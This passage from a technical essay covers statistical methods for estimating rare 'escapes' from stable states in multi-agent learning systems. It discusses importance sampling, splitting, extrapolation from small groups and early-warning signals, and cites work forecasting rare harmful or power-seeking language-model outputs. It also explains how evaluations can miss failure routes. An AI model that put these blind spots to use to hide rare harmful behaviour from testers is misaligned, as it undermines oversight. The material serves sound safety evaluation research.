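$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i),$$

where Φ is 1 if the trajectory contains an escape and 0 otherwise. As Wu and Hilton explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the correct weights make this estimate unbiased.

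For the 20 stag hunters who play in rounds, we can raise the error rate from 5% to 30%. At least six agents then err in 58% of rounds, instead of one round in 3,000. A round with exactly six errors gets the weight

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.30}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{14}=0.00154,$$

and rounds with more errors get smaller weights. A hundred simulated rounds estimate the escape probability with a relative error of about 18%. Plain simulation would need about 93,000 rounds.

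The weights are harder to control over long trajectories because the discrepancies at each step multiply. A 1% discrepancy at each of 1,000 steps changes the weight by a factor of about 21,000 if all the discrepancies are in the same direction. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in language models by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for differing too much from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates, each using 128 samples from the retrained GPT-2, typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The tests used text from a single model. A group of interacting agents would produce longer trajectories, so errors in the weights could build up over more steps.

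### When the simulation misses the real route

Both methods can give precise but wrong answers if escapes mostly follow a route that the researcher did not expect. Suppose 100 stag hunters err independently, except that a common fault makes them all err in one round out of 1,000. A researcher who raises only the independent error rate and simulates 100 rounds has a 90% chance of seeing no common fault. The estimate will then be close to 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per round, while the true probability is about 0.001. The weights will look stable because the sample contains no rounds with the common fault. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights do not guarantee that the samples cover the unobserved routes.

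Bréhier and colleagues tested splitting on a particle that moves at random between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. When they measured progress by distance from the starting valley, 45% of the successful runs of the algorithm used only the upper channel and 52% only the lower. When they measured it by horizontal position, fewer than one in 1,000 used only the upper channel, but those runs gave much higher estimates. In one setting, the largest 1,000 of six million estimates accounted for about three quarters of the average. A few hundred runs would probably have given a value almost four times too low, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

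The theorem still holds, since the average over enough runs is correct. Bréhier and colleagues suggest comparing several measures of progress. If the resulting confidence intervals do not overlap, there are too few runs. Overlap is weaker evidence that there are enough, because the runs may miss the same route under every measure.

For learning agents, an obvious measure of progress such as the cooperation rate can be a poor basis for choosing stages. While unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players by neutral drift, the share of unconditional cooperators would track progress that the cooperation rate misses. The ideal measure is the probability of escaping from the current state, but calculating it would mean solving the original problem.

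Tests on language models show that the number of samples needed depends heavily on how progress is measured. Liu and colleagues use a method related to splitting that groups partial texts by their apparent progress, copies those in rare groups and thins out the common ones. A small model produced a toxic story from one prompt with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. When the method grouped texts first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in the best cases. With the toxicity score alone, it needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, and with random groups 5.6 times as many.

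The paper also reports that the average estimate differed from the reference value by 1% to 4% with the activation-based groups, 50% with the score alone and 73% with random groups. These percentages are less informative because the reference value has an error of about 28%, as it is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

A method can also estimate a rare event's probability as zero because it never finds the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that this often happens with importance sampling over input texts, which finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs. They reduce this problem by applying splitting to the model's internal activations instead. But their method draws new activations from a fitted distribution, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

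### Extrapolating from small groups

Escapes are frequent in small groups, so a researcher can measure them there and extrapolate to larger ones. If the escape time grows exponentially with the number of agents, a plot of its logarithm against that number approaches a straight line, whose slope is the escape barrier per agent. The plot can also use batch size instead of the number of agents.

For the Stag Hunt in which agents revise one at a time, the exact mean exit times are:

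| Agents | Mean revisions per agent before the escape |
|---|---|
| 8 | 77 |
| 12 | 154 |
| 16 | 327 |
| 20 | 715 |
| 24 | 1,600 |

A straight line through the logarithms has a slope of 0.190 and predicts about 3 billion revisions per agent for a group of 100. The correct number is 21 billion. This sevenfold error is small for an extrapolation over seven orders of magnitude, but it cannot be detected from the line alone. The slope is still rising towards its final value of 0.225 because the prefactor also changes with group size.

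Rounding can cause larger errors. A group of 23 escapes after about 335 revisions per agent, sooner than a group of 20, because six hare hunters are enough for an escape at either size. Comparing only these two sizes would wrongly suggest that larger groups are less stable. The group sizes in the table are multiples of four to avoid this problem.

DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, compared formulas for the exit time with 1,000 simulated escapes at each of several mutation rates, in a population of 1,000. The formulas matched the simulations at the lower simulated rates but were inaccurate close to the rate at which a stable state disappears, where the barrier is low and this population is too small for the theory. At mutation rates below about 6%, escapes took too long to simulate, so they could not check the formulas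 where they would be most useful. Extrapolating to larger populations also magnifies any error in the slope of the natural log of escape time against population size. If the slope is wrong by 0.01 per agent, adding 100 agents changes the prediction by a factor of 2.7, and adding 1,000 changes it by a factor of 22,000.

The most serious extrapolation errors occur when large groups escape in a different way from small ones. Suppose a common fault makes all the stag hunters err together in one round out of a million. In the version with rounds, groups of up to 20 escape within about 3,000 rounds on average, so the fault hardly affects the measurements. Extending the line fitted to those measurements gives a mean wait of hundreds of billions of rounds for 100 agents, but the fault limits it to a million. Neutral drift can also become the main way large groups escape, because its rate does not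 fall exponentially with population size.

The agents themselves may also change with group or batch size. Language-model agents that see everyone's opinion can respond more weakly to a majority in a larger group, and a larger batch changes a Q-learner's average update as well as the noise. Using splitting to take measurements at one or two intermediate sizes would help detect such changes.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

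In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large one. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that it produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it produces one. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger sample.

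For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast probability for the top query in 100,000 is about 1 in 60, far higher than for any query tested.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72%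 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes fails badly. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions were much closer, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude.

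Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Agents that keep learning violate this assumption even if their users never change. For example, after 30 defections, one of the Q-learners that cooperated for two million steps defected about 40 times as often as it had early on. Testing more copies of the early agents would have improved the estimate of the early rate but not of the later one.

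A researcher could adapt the method by saving the agents' complete states at many points in long runs, using these states in place of the queries, and measuring the probability of an escape from each one. This would cover slow changes during the runs, but not states that the agents reach only after the runs end. Learning also makes uses dependent on one another. If the agents share what they learn, one escape can change the risk for all of them, so multiplying a single probability by the number of uses no longer gives the expected number of independent failures.

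### Models that keep the noise

A model that includes noise could in principle predict escapes without simulating them. For Q-learners on a network, Geng and colleagues track the whole distribution of value estimates instead of only its average. If $p_t(Q)$ is the density of agents with estimates Q, it changes according to

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\mu p_t)+\frac12\nabla\cdot\big[\nabla\cdot(\Sigma p_t)\big].$$

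The first term moves the distribution along the average learning direction μ. The second spreads it out according to Σ, which contains the variances and covariances of the random updates. The full model also tracks which situation each pair of neighbours is in. It assumes that an agent's second neighbours are distributed like its direct neighbours, to keep the equations manageable.

For a small learning rate α, the drift is of order α and the spreading is of order α², so Geng and colleagues drop the spreading term and compare the reduced equation with simulations. In the main test, 100 agents on a lattice, with a learning rate of 0.001, played a Prisoner's Dilemma whose benefits depended on past cooperation. All the agents learned to cooperate, and the predicted average behaviour closely matched the mean of ten runs. The prediction also matched simulations on random networks with different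 numbers of neighbours. The reduced equation relies on situations changing much faster than agents learn, and larger learning rates weakened this separation.

These tests support the model's account of typical learning, but they did not check its noise term, which the reduced equation lacks. The ten runs were nearly identical, so none contained an escape. Ten runs without an escape are still compatible with an escape probability of up to 26% per run. Models with almost the same typical fluctuations can also have very different exit times, as the three noise models for the Stag Hunt did.

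Even the full equation would not predict the escape of a whole population. Individual agents can differ by chance, but their distribution follows a deterministic path, as if the population were infinite. If all-stag is stable, a few agents may try hare, but their share never fluctuates enough to move everyone to the other equilibrium. Modelling such an escape would require random variation in the distribution, of order $1/\sqrt N$ for N agents. The diffusion approximation would then add its own error, which can be exponentially large. A proper test would compare predicted and simulated escape times at several population sizes and learning rates where escapes are common enough to count.

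### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is about to leave a stable state. If small deviations decay at rate λ and the noise has variance σ² per unit of time, the variance of the deviations is σ²/(2λ), and the correlation between values a time s apart is $e^{-\lambda s}$. λ falls as a state gradually loses stability. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the variance and raises the correlation between values one time unit apart from 0.37 to 0.61.

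An escape caused by noise alone can happen without any change in λ. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers debate the value of warning signals in this case, because the system does not approach a point where it loses stability. The 20 stag hunters, for example, are equally stable in every round before six of them err at once. Stability measures for neural-network agents, such as Lyapunov exponents, have a similar limit, because they describe the current attractor rather than how hard it is for noise to push the system out of it.

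Testing early warning signals on past collapses can make them look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that die out once they fall below a threshold, with all parameters constant. Variance and autocorrelation rose before many of the 266 chance collapses they examined, more often than in runs chosen without regard to collapse. An escaping population takes a quick series of steps away from equilibrium, which raises both measures if the steps fill enough of the observation window. At that moment the population is still more likely to return to equilibrium than to collapse.

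The fallacy in the title is to confuse how often a signal comes before a collapse with how often a collapse follows a signal. Suppose one period in 1,000 comes before a collapse, and the signal appears in 60% of those periods and 10% of the others. Then only 0.6% of signals are followed by a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which include the cases without a collapse. They also fitted a model of gradual loss of stability to the 266 collapses, which gave no false alarms.

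Early warning signals can also fail when stability really is declining. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that they may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Escapes become more frequent as the barrier falls, so noise may cause one before there is enough data to measure the signals. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a signal appears only if the measured quantity responds strongly to the part of the system that is losing stability, and variance and autocorrelation can rise just because the noise changes.

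While unconditional cooperators are replacing tit-for-tat players, the payoff of a deliberately introduced defector meets this last condition, but the cooperation rate does not. A chance escape leaves much less time to react, because the final climb to the threshold is quick.
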